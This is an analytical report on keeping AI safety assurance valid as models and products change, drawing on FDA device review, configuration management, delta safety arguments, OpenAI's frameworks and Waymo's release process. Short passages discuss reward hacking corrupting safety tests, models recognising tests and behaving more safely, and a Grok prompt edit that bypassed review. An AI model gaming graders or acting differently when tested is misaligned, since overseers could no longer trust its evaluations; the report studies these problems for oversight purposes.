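Most of the FDA's figures measure how long it takes to examine evidence, much of which manufacturers gather in laboratory and clinical studies before they apply. Many manufacturers also ask the agency what evidence it will want. The FDA had counted 4,198 such requests for fiscal 2025, each with its own target of up to 70 days for a written answer. The days or weeks that AI testers describe are mostly spent producing evidence, so a week of AI testing and a 320-day device review cover different work. A full comparison would add years of clinical work to the device side and any tests the developer ran during training to the AI side.

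Device reviewers also know much more about what can go wrong. The FDA generally sends the first device of a new kind to an outside panel of experts, and stops sending devices of that kind once it understands the main safety and effectiveness questions and can address them itself. Only three of the 67 PMA applications it filed from 2024 went to a panel, and none of the 86 from 2025 did. So the observed review times are mostly for familiar kinds of product. With frontier models, researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the main dangers, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. By the FDA's logic, such models would belong with first-of-a-kind devices, for which the target is 320 FDA days.

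The lack of agreed tests also limits what AI regulators could copy from faster review pathways. The Special 510(k) can be quick because there is already an agreed way to test the change. An AI regulator could set the same 30-day limit, but its reviewers would have to spend much of that time deciding what evidence to accept.

The length of a review is weak evidence of its quality, as the 737 MAX shows. Whether reviewers ever reject applications is better evidence. About one in six of the 510(k) submissions that the FDA accepted for review in fiscal 2024 did not end in clearance. The agency rejected 141 of them as not equivalent to an existing device, and most of the others were withdrawn or deleted without a decision. Some companies may have withdrawn for commercial reasons, so the one-in-six figure may overstate the effect of review, but the FDA clearly does more than confirm what manufacturers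 tell it.

Long reviews also make patients wait for effective drugs. To shorten the wait, the FDA aims to decide four months sooner on drugs that may significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Its proposed drug agreement for 2028 to 2032 would keep the present targets, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*, so neither the agency nor the industry appears to expect much faster reviews soon.

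Reviewing AI updates before release may delay safety improvements. In October 2025, OpenAI changed how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress. A 90-day review would have kept the older behaviour in use until around January 2026. The FDA lets manufacturers of high-risk devices make certain safety improvements, such as strengthening a warning on the label, before it approves them. AI developers would need a similar exception, and the regulator would need a way to stop them from presenting ordinary updates as safety fixes.

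## What exactly is assured when a model and its product keep changing?

A manufacturer that submits a medical device for review has to tell the regulator exactly what the device is, and it can't freely change the design afterwards. It is less obvious what a reviewer of an AI product should examine, because the developer can change almost anything about a product sold as "Claude" or "ChatGPT". Engineers in older industries deal with this problem through configuration management, which means keeping an exact record of a system's parts and settings.

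### Configuration management in four steps

1. Engineers list the components that could affect safety.
2. They record a configuration baseline, which is the exact set of components and settings to which the assurance claim applies.
3. They control changes. Nobody alters anything in the baseline until a person with the power to refuse has considered the effects, and each approved change produces a new baseline.
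4. They audit the running system against the record, because people make mistakes and sometimes skip the approval.

If a developer claims that its model, with the present filters, does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon, the baseline has to include each filter's version and strictness. When an engineer wants to loosen a filter, change control should block the change until somebody has checked whether the claim would still be true. If the engineer loosens it anyway, the audit should find that the servers don't match the record.

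Listing the components takes judgement. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes this as drawing a system boundary, usually with the parts the designer controls inside it and the rest of the world outside. If the boundary is too small, nobody addresses some of the risks, and if it is too big, the designer has to answer for things it can't control. The boundary is hard to draw when a hospital connects a model to its patient records, because the developer controls the model and the hospital controls the connection.

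### The parts of an AI product

All nine components in the table can change without a new model name.

| Component | What it does | How it can change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces, which determine how the model responds | The developer trains the model further and swaps in the result |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | An employee edits the text |
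| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code or send email | The developer or the customer adds one |
| Safety classifiers | Separate models that screen requests and answers | The developer retrains them or makes them more lenient |
| Model routing | Determines which model or server handles a request | The developer redirects traffic |
| Sampling settings | Control how the system picks each word from the model's predictions | The developer or the customer changes a number |
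| Memory | Stores details from past conversations for use in later ones | It grows as a person uses the product |
| Serving software | Runs the weights on the developer's chips | Engineers install an update |
| User permissions | Determine which files, accounts and features the model can reach | The customer's administrator changes them |

A model name is therefore a poor substitute for a baseline. The name Gemini 3.7 Flash can lead to two different models, and Fable and Mythos are two names for one model. Some developers offer businesses dated snapshots of a model, which helps keep the weights constant but not the items in the other eight rows of the table.

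The developer doesn't control everything in the table. The product stores different memories for each user and each business sets its own permissions, so a popular product exists in a huge number of configurations even when the developer changes nothing. The developer can record the exact weights and prompt, but only limits on memory and permissions, such as how much the product may store and which actions always need the user's consent.

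### When behaviour changed but the weights did not

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. VentureBeat reproduced xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

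So xAI already had a form of change control, and somebody got around it. This was apparently not the first time, because the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not explain how the change had got through, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the new checks would have prevented it.

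xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public website for code. This gives outsiders part of a baseline to read, but they still can't audit it. Someone who can bypass review and edit the live prompt can leave the published copy as it was, and users would have to notice the difference from Grok's replies, as they did in May.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints about Claude that summer to three faults in the systems that run it. The faults came from changes that Anthropic's engineers had made deliberately.

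The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected much more often than others, because follow-up questions were likely to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach every platform until 18 September, six weeks after the error began.

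The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally made Claude produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code. The third came from an attempt to improve how Claude selects words. Engineers removed a workaround because they believed they had solved the problem behind it, but this exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for Google's chips. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Whether the bug appeared depended on what ran before it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

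Anthropic's usual testing included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users before wider release. These tests missed the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Comparing Claude's weights with the recorded ones would have caught none of these faults. Comparing the software might not have caught the compiler bug either, since the version with the bug was the one Anthropic had meant to install. An audit therefore has to check both what the live product contains and how it behaves. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

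The postmortem covers answer quality, and Anthropic reported no dangerous answers from the faults. Still, a fault that discards the most probable word could plausibly disrupt a refusal too. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and the faults affected them differently, so a safety test on one platform would be weak evidence about a fault confined to another.

### Did the testers have the released model?

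Outside testers sometimes evaluate a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that the public never gets. OpenAI has responded to critics of this practice by saying that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, The Decoder reported.

Even so, the testers' baseline differs from the released one in its most important component, the weights. "Nearly identical" could mean, for example, that the two sets of weights are numerically close or that the developer did little training in between. The models could behave differently in either case. OpenAI had also intended only a small change with the o4-mini update that it later withdrew.

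OpenAI could support its reply by describing what training came after the checkpoint, running the same automated tests on both versions and publishing the differences. That would take fairly little work. Repeating weeks of expert attacks or a study with human participants would take much more, so OpenAI would have to argue that those results still apply to the later version. The argument would be fairly convincing if the last stage of training only adjusted tone, and much less so if it taught the model to use new tools.

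### Letting outsiders check which system was tested

At present, outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that the tested system is the one on sale. Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes a way to change this. Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, starts from a comparison with operating systems. Anyone who can rebuild the software from its source can compute a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint for a file, and compare it with the published one. Tang considers this normal even for proprietary systems, which is generous (it is much more common for open-source ones), but the comparison is still useful. Tang proposes three steps:

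1. The developer includes a hash in the identifier of every model version it deploys. It also makes the model's output repeatable, so that the same input gives the same answer.
2. It runs the tests for the system card inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps a complete and unalterable record.
3. It deposits a copy of the deployed system, to be opened under conditions set in advance, such as when public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. Outsiders can then check the hash and repeat the tests.

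A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts whatever it is working on, so even the machine's owner can't read it. It can also sign a report containing the hashes of the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can rely on such a report. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads. Anyone can rebuild all but the lowest layers from public source code and get the same hashes. For the lowest layers, they have to trust the chip maker. Each party compares the hashes before sending in any data.

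In 2026, Google, OpenMined and several partners tried a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which the evaluators never saw the model's weights and Google never saw the evaluators' questions. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

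*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents double-blind evaluation mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training. Proving what ran inside an enclave during a test does not prove that customers get the same thing. Proving that would require similar reports from the servers that answer customers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes roughly this and describes a prototype. Users could verify that they are talking to a model that passed the audit, and could send a regulator a prompt, its answer and the signed proof as evidence of a shortcoming in the audit.

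There are practical obstacles. Google's trial used a small model and a single type of enclave, while Anthropic has to split its models across tens of chips or more. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude, and Google owned both the model and the cloud in this trial. Tang's repeatable output would be hard to provide on servers like Anthropic's, where the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

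A hash can prove that two models are identical but not that they are nearly identical, because changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely. It also doesn't describe the model's properties. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that someone who can't inspect a secret program learns from its hash only that "something with this digest is running". Imamura proposes running the audit inside an enclave and tying the result to the hash. Even then, the developer could run many audits and reveal only the good ones. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one frontier lab did something similar on a public leaderboard, testing 27 private variants and publishing the best score. To prevent such selective reporting, Imamura would have the people relying on the result specify in advance which audits they require.

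### Three kinds of claim

Better records would show what has changed, but the developer still has to decide what it is claiming. Here are three versions of the claim about biological weapons.

| | One frozen configuration | Every configuration within stated limits | The process that produces configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | This model, with this prompt and these filters, gives a novice no material help | The same holds for any prompt, tool or filter setting that stays within these limits | We release nothing until it has passed these checks |
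| Evidence | Tests of that exact configuration, and proof that it is the one running | Tests of the worst cases within the limits, an argument that they are the worst, and checks that the product stays inside | Records of decisions, and a measured rate of catching bad changes |
| How long it stays true | Until a relevant component changes, often days; sooner if attackers find a new method | Until a change crosses a limit or an assumption fails; possibly until the next model | As long as the staff, tools and incentives stay much the same |
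| What it leaves unproved | Anything about the next configuration | Anything outside the limits, and combinations that nobody thought to test | That any particular release is safe |

The claim about a frozen configuration is the easiest to test, but it also goes out of date the fastest. If relevant product changes come about every ten days, as they did at Anthropic in October 2026, a claim that took two weeks to establish would often be out of date by the time testing finished.

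Setting limits solves part of this problem. Car engineers set similar limits by stating the roads and weather in which an automated vehicle may drive, which they call its operational design domain. Long explains that engineers argue for safety within such a domain and usually consider only intended use. An AI developer must also consider deliberate misuse, such as someone trying to make a weapon. The limits therefore have to cover what an attacker could do with the product as well as what the developer plans to change.

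The nine components can be combined in too many ways to test them all. If each had only three possible states, there would be 19,683 configurations, and testing them one after another, at an hour each, would take more than two years. Testers have to look for the worst cases instead, perhaps by choosing the most lenient filter, the widest permissions and the most powerful tools. This works if loosening each setting makes the product more dangerous in a predictable way, which isn't always the case. For example, a tool that is harmless alone may become dangerous once the model also has a record of what it did last week.

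Some limits are also much easier to write than others. A developer can specify a maximum number of agents or a list of permitted websites, and software can enforce both. System prompts are harder to limit because they are ordinary text, and nobody knows how to measure how much an edit changes the model's behaviour. A few added words were probably enough to cause the Grok incident. The practical limit for prompts would be something like "any prompt that passes these tests", which would protect only against problems the tests can detect.

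A claim about a developer's process can last longest because it doesn't describe the product. Suppose a developer makes 36 safety-relevant changes a year, a tenth of them would cause harm, and its review catches 95% of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful change would get through every five or six years. That rate might be acceptable if the change makes answers worse, but not if it helps somebody make a weapon. The 95% would also be hard to establish from fewer than four harmful changes a year. The developer could plant faulty changes to test its reviewers, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

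### An assured system under weekly change

No developer can truthfully say that "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is assured if the name refers to whatever is running that week. Freezing the product would make the claim precise, but it would delay security fixes, and the memories the product stores about users would still grow.

The most defensible assurance claim would cover only one set of weights, on named serving platforms, within written limits on everything else that affects safety. The developer would check each change against those limits before making it, and keep testing the live product in case the check was wrong. A new email tool would need a safety review unless the limits already allowed for it, but a price cut or a new button would not. New weights would always need a new claim, although some of the old evidence might still apply.

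On this definition, a developer could change its product every week and still have an assured system for most of the eight weeks between top models. But before launch it would have to set limits wide enough to cover the changes it expected to make, which means testing combinations it might never sell. A developer that tested only the launch configuration would be left with a frozen claim, which its first significant product change could invalidate.

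## Can a developer re-argue only what an update changes?

A developer who releases new weights needs a new assurance claim, but rewriting the whole safety case would be wasteful when some of the old evidence still applies. A delta argument covers only what an update changes and reuses the earlier safety case for the rest. It works when engineers can tell what the update affects, which is often possible for changes to the product around a model but mostly not for changes to the model itself.

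### How a delta argument works

By the 1990s, British safety standards told engineers to keep their safety cases up to date but gave little advice on how to do it. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, proposed a method in 2001, after discussing the problem with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. Adapted slightly to software updates, it goes like this:

1. Describe the change, and mark each part of the safety case that it directly puts in doubt.
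2. Trace which other claims depend on those parts. Engineers call this change impact analysis.
3. Repair the damage. This usually means retesting, but engineers can also weaken a claim or restrict the conditions it covers.
4. Justify keeping everything else, by recording why the old evidence still applies.
5. Decide whether the case as a whole still holds, working down from the top claim to the evidence. A repair can damage another part of the argument, in which case the engineers go round again.

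Tracing a change's effects requires a map of the argument. Kelly and McDermid draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Assumptions and operating conditions, which they call context, are at the side. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads up to the claims that rely on it, while doubt about context also spreads down, because every claim below inherits the same conditions. The rules deliberately flag everything that a change could affect, so an engineer then has to rule out the false alarms.

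In one of their examples, a nuclear reactor's safety system must respond within five seconds. The evidence for this claim is a code analysis, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and a set of tests. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim, but the case for it is weaker. The engineers can accept the weakness, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they update that number and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

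The case still holds because it has a margin and a second, independent source of evidence. Kelly and McDermid compare a margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs a change before the claims above it are affected. An AI developer who expects frequent updates could build both into a safety case from the start.

The fourth step is probably the easiest to skip, because nobody has to produce anything new. But wrongly deciding that a change has "no impact" can hide all of the change's further consequences, so under the method, engineers should record these decisions. The first step can also go wrong. British trains had a buzzer that warned drivers when they passed a signal at danger. If it sounded too often, drivers might learn to cancel it by instinct, and a safety case that assumed they would respond would become false even though nobody had altered the train.

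Engineers can limit how much of a safety case a change affects by dividing the case into modules. Each module has a contract that states what that part of the system guarantees and what it needs from the other parts. When a carmaker replaces a braking computer, it re-argues the braking module and checks that the new computer still meets the contract. If it does, the rest of the case can stay as it is. Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, consider the related problem of extending the safety case for software in one application to its use in another. They warn that reuse is hard to justify for software because its parts interact in complex ways.

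### One safety case, two updates

The developer in the earlier example claims that its model, with its present prompt and filters, gives a novice no material help in making a biological weapon. The table shows how much of the safety case the developer could keep after each of two updates. In the first, it edits the system prompt to ask for shorter answers with fewer unnecessary warnings. In the second, it gives the model another round of reinforcement learning to make it better at planning long software projects.

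| Part of the safety case | New system prompt | Further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of how an attack could happen, and limits on acceptable help | Keep | Keep, unless the model has gained a new kind of ability |
| Capability tests and uplift study | Keep, if testers used their own prompts | Redo |
| Record that testers got the best out of the model | Keep | Redo |
| Forecast of gains from better prompting and tools | Keep | Redo from a new starting point |
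| How often the model refuses harmful requests | Retest | Retest |
| How often the filters catch what the model lets through | Retest | Retest |
| Evidence that the model behaves in tests as it does in use | Keep, after a spot check | Redo |

The new prompt seems to affect only two of the seven parts, but the tracing rules flag every claim under the top one. This is because the top claim covers the model "with its present prompt", which makes the prompt part of the context. The engineer has to clear most of the flagged claims one by one. The capability tests can stay if they never depended on the prompt that customers get. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes tests of this sort, which use the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. If participants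 in the uplift study had used the ordinary product, the developer would have to explain why the old prompt made no difference to the result.

The developer does need to repeat the refusal and filter tests, because a model that gives fewer warnings might also refuse less, and the filters would now be screening shorter answers. Suppose the safety case allows 5% of harmful test requests to succeed, the old product let through 2%, and the new one lets through 3%. The new result is still within the limit, so the claims that depend on it stand. At 6%, the developer would have to tighten a filter or rewrite the prompt, then run the tests again because the repair is also a change. Automated tests can be rerun quickly.

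A prompt edit that affects few claims in the safety argument can still change the model's behaviour a great deal, as happened with Grok in May 2025. A delta argument for a prompt edit is therefore only as good as the tests of how the model behaves under the new prompt.

A model that learns to plan long software projects may also get better at planning laboratory work, as a person might, even though the reinforcement learning appears unrelated to biology. The developer therefore has to repeat the capability tests and the search for the best prompts, as it would for any new model, and start its forecast of future gains from what the model can do now. The filters are separate models and haven't changed, but how often they catch something depends on what the main model writes.

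A developer can't trace an update's effects through a model because nobody knows which weights affect which abilities. The reactor engineers knew which code determined the response time. Training adjusts a huge number of weights together, and the same weights contribute to many different abilities, so the developer can't divide them into a biology module and a software module with a contract between them. The developer can compare the model's behaviour before and after training, but only on the tests it thinks to run. OpenAI found the side effect of its o4-mini update only after deploying the update.

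Reinforcement learning could also undermine the last row of the table, on which most of the others depend. A model can learn to earn high rewards without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that has learned to exploit the graders in training might do the same in a safety test, which would make the capability, refusal and uplift results all doubtful. Kelly and McDermid admit that their method has trouble with this kind of dependence between results. The tree shows which claims rely on which evidence, but not which pieces of evidence rely on each other, so engineers have to record those links separately.

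OpenAI has not treated further reinforcement learning as a small change either. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run on hold in August 2026 while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. Applying results from a small run to a large one is another way of reusing evidence. The developer has to assume that the large run will produce much the same behaviour, and this assumption is weakest for abilities that appear only with more training.

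After a round of training, the developer can still reuse the attack analysis, the structure of the argument, the test questions and the instructions for running a study with human participants. This saves a good deal of work, because these take experts a long time to design. But the developer can't reuse most of the results, so the delta argument becomes closer to a template that the developer fills in again for each model.

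### Can software trace the changes?

Researchers have long been building automatic tools that would help with the tracing. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 and found 26 different methods. Yet engineers in industry were still updating their safety cases by hand.

Most of the methods flag too much, because they mark every part of the safety case linked to the change, including parts that are still valid. The exceptions tend to cover very specific changes. One of the most precise treats every change as a new hardware failure rate, and a language model has no comparable number. Fifteen of the 26 methods find only the directly affected parts and do not trace the effects through the rest of the argument. Nine offer no guidance on how to update the safety case afterwards.

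More seriously for AI, Cârlan and colleagues found no method that handles a change in the assumptions behind an argument, so an engineer has to check by hand everything that depends on the changed assumption. AI developers would often have this problem, because many of the changes they worry about affect assumptions. For example, attackers may discover a new way past the filters, or a customer may connect the model to laboratory equipment, even though the developer's software stays the same.

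Cârlan and different colleagues adapted some of this work to frontier AI in 2024. Their proposed Dynamic Safety Case Management System would connect claims to measurements of the live system and alert the developer when a measurement crosses a set limit. The developer would then revise the affected part of the argument, with some of the work automated. This would be useful for something like a refusal rate, which a developer can measure every day, but less so for an uplift study, because nobody can measure uplift continuously. The developer also has to know which measurements matter for a claim, and may not know that after a round of training.

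### When does OpenAI reassess an update?

AI companies use rules, or triggers, in their safety frameworks to decide which changes need a new assessment, instead of tracing the effects of every update through a safety case. OpenAI has published three overlapping sets of these triggers.

| Source of the rule | What triggers an assessment | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model for release; a much more capable agent; a significant change in how a model is deployed; an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Runs automated tests, and adds expert work if its safety advisers ask for it |
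| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk; also a check every six months | Assesses the risk again and updates its report on the model as appropriate |
| Stage reviews, November 2026 | A model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release | Holds a safety review before the model can advance |

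OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to a delta argument. OpenAI explained that its tests had to become faster because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Each model that the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with a warning score set in advance. If the model stays below that score, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can decide that no further testing is necessary. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

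It is sensible to use the automated test in place of a slow and expensive study, and the deep dive to check that the test is a good substitute. But the developer is reusing, without saying so, the earlier finding that a score below the warning level means the risk is low. Suppose experts confirm this for one model, and the next model is much better at interpreting photographs of failed experiments. A written biology test might give both models the same score, although the second is more useful to a novice. OpenAI calls for "periodic" deep dives without saying how often. It would be safer to require one after any training that could plausibly break the link between the score and the risk.

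Under the framework, OpenAI also ordinarily takes no additional safety measures when it fine-tunes a model that it has judged to be below its "High" level of capability, or distils one by training a smaller model to imitate it, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This exemption matters less now that the company's strongest models are above that level. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", the level above High, for cyberattacks.

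Similarly, OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards, and little stress-testing, beyond what it has already done for earlier ones. This is in effect a delta argument. It is reasonable when the new model resembles the old one, but a filter that caught nearly all of the old model's harmful answers may do worse on a new model that phrases its answers differently.

Some updates could avoid triggering any of these rules. The 2025 triggers are mostly about capability, so they are poorly suited to an update that makes a model more willing to help an attacker but no more capable of it. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but by then the update may already be in use. The trigger for incremental updates is also slightly circular, because it applies when an update causes an unexpectedly large gain in capability, which the company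 may not discover unless it tests the update first.

Another gap is in the coverage of changes to a released product, such as a new prompt or a looser filter. These changes do not move the model to another stage, so the November reviews need not apply. OpenAI decides whether they count as a "significant change" in deployment, and its Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The governance framework partly covers these changes, because it lists new uses or integrations that materially increase risk as a reason to update the report. That rule is for models subject to the EU's AI Act, and it relies on OpenAI noticing the increase.

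The six-month check in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's capabilities with those at the last update of its report. This seems a good way to catch small changes that add up, but the check can come too late. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is due to leave ChatGPT before a six-month check would take place. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, which would be the case roughly half the time at its present rate of release.

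The company says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Requiring those tests for every change to the weights would close much of the gap, and would probably take little extra work because the tests already exist.

### How Waymo approves each software release

The best evidence that a company can repeat its safety assurance comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, has to decide again whether its driving software is safe enough before it releases safety-relevant updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

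*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo decides whether to release software. Staff judge each release against twelve criteria. For one, they simulate conflicts that other road users cause, such as a car pulling out, and compare the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. For another, they predict collisions per million miles at each severity level and compare them with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

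Each method has an owner, who writes a report on each release. A steering committee of senior leaders uses these reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, so nobody can lower a target after seeing the results. A single event can block a release, and this has happened.

The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the release gradually, limit the fleet's total miles, and divide those miles between cities according to how well Waymo understands each one.

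Waymo applies its full set of criteria to every release, so its process is not really a delta argument. The company reuses the methods, the benchmarks and the structure of the argument, but it reuses driving data from earlier releases only where that data is still relevant to how the new software behaves. Much of Waymo's driving software also comes from machine learning, so its engineers have a similar problem tracing what a round of training has changed. An AI developer would be left with much the same kind of template after further reinforcement learning, and Waymo's process suggests that a company can keep using such a template without tracing every change.

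The account is limited as evidence because all its authors work for Waymo, and they publish neither the numerical targets nor the time a review takes. The final judgement is qualitative, because Favarò and colleagues do not think anyone can yet combine all the different risks into one number. Regulators have some control over where the cars may drive. Waymo told another state regulator that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a larger operating area and set of conditions on 21 November 2025. But Waymo's own board approves each software release.

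### What AI developers would need

Waymo can define its cars' task by limiting them to particular roads and weather. People use a general-purpose model for whatever they like, so its developer has no comparable list of conditions to test. Waymo also approves one combination of hardware and software in a specific vehicle, whereas an AI developer's customers add their own tools and data after the release.

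Waymo can also measure the result more easily. Collisions and near misses happen often enough to count, and human drivers provide a benchmark, so the company can check after a release whether its prediction was right. An AI developer can count refusals or successful attacks on its filters, but it can't wait to see how many biological attacks follow, and it may never learn whether it underestimated that risk.

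A limit on miles also reduces Waymo's risk fairly predictably, because a fleet that drives half as far should have about half as many collisions. Halving the number of chatbot users would do less to prevent a catastrophe if one determined attacker is among those who remain. Developers can restrict access to people they trust, as OpenAI's framework allows, but then they need evidence about the users as well as the model.

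Finally, developers of frontier models have to consider that a model may recognise a test and behave more safely during it. This possibility weakens the automated tests on which frequent re-assurance depends. Waymo, by contrast, has little reason to fear that its software will recognise that a junction is simulated and drive more carefully there.

Some AI products come closer to meeting these conditions than others. A coding assistant with no internet access, a fixed set of tools and a sealed workspace has something like a limited operating area. Its developer could count the security flaws in the code it writes and compare that with the number in human programmers' code. The developer would still have to retest the whole product after each round of training, but would know much better what to test. The same company's general chatbot, perhaps running on the same weights, would need a much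 broader safety case.

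## Is it enough to show that a new model is no worse than the last?

After a round of training, a developer has to redo most of the test results in its safety case. It could save work by asking an easier question: is the new model any worse than the one it replaces? This comparative argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The old model was acceptably safe.
2. The new model is no worse.
3. Therefore the new model is acceptably safe.

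Comparing two models is easier than measuring the danger of one. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help cause a disaster, but testers can send two models the same requests and count the harmful answers. Some faults in the test matter less because both models face the same requests. People also don't have to agree on how safe is safe enough if they accept the old model.

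Either premise can be false. Even when both are true, the conclusion follows only if people use the two models in similar ways and a failure of either does about the same damage. The comparison is more reliable as a reason to withhold a model than as a reason to release one. A developer that finds its new model is worse has good grounds for holding it back, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

### Comparative rules for trains and medical devices

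French railways use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"). A new railway system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in service. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one of several ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. Because the rule applies to overall safety, engineers can trade one risk against another. For example, a driverless metro may introduce new dangers at the platform doors if it removes a greater danger from drivers' mistakes.

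The rule suits railways because a new line does much the same job as an old one, and operators have decades of accident records to calculate the old line's risk from. Frontier AI developers have neither advantage. They also have no agreed way to add up different kinds of risk, so in an "overall" comparison they could decide that better resistance to hackers makes up for worse honesty.

The FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices also compares a new device with an older one, known as the predicate. The new device can count as "substantially equivalent" only if it has the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

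The first premise is often the weak point. A predicate may have reached the market through its own comparison with an earlier device, and the chain can go back to products on sale before May 1976, when the law first required the FDA to review devices before sale. Perhaps nobody ever showed that the first device in the chain was safe.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of comparisons behind an artificial hip made by DePuy. The chain included 95 devices over more than five decades, some of them old designs that surgeons had abandoned. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Each comparison may have looked reasonable at the time, but together they were a poor substitute for testing the hip in patients.

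*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 510(k) devices that had the FDA's most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had a predicate, the older device used for comparison, with the same type of recall. New devices with such predicates were about six times as likely to have a serious recall as devices without them. Weak predicates may not explain all of this difference, because some kinds of device are riskier than others whichever predicate the manufacturer picks. Still, a reviewer who accepts a comparison should check that the old product is acceptable today, since its faults may have been discovered after its approval.

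### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gave the argument that a new model is no worse than the last a limited role in European regulation. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

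The developer first needs a "safe reference model". The main conditions appear in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have been through the Code's full risk assessment and been covered in a report received by the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code treats this last condition as met for a company's own models.

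The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as biological weapons, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards that would raise the risk.

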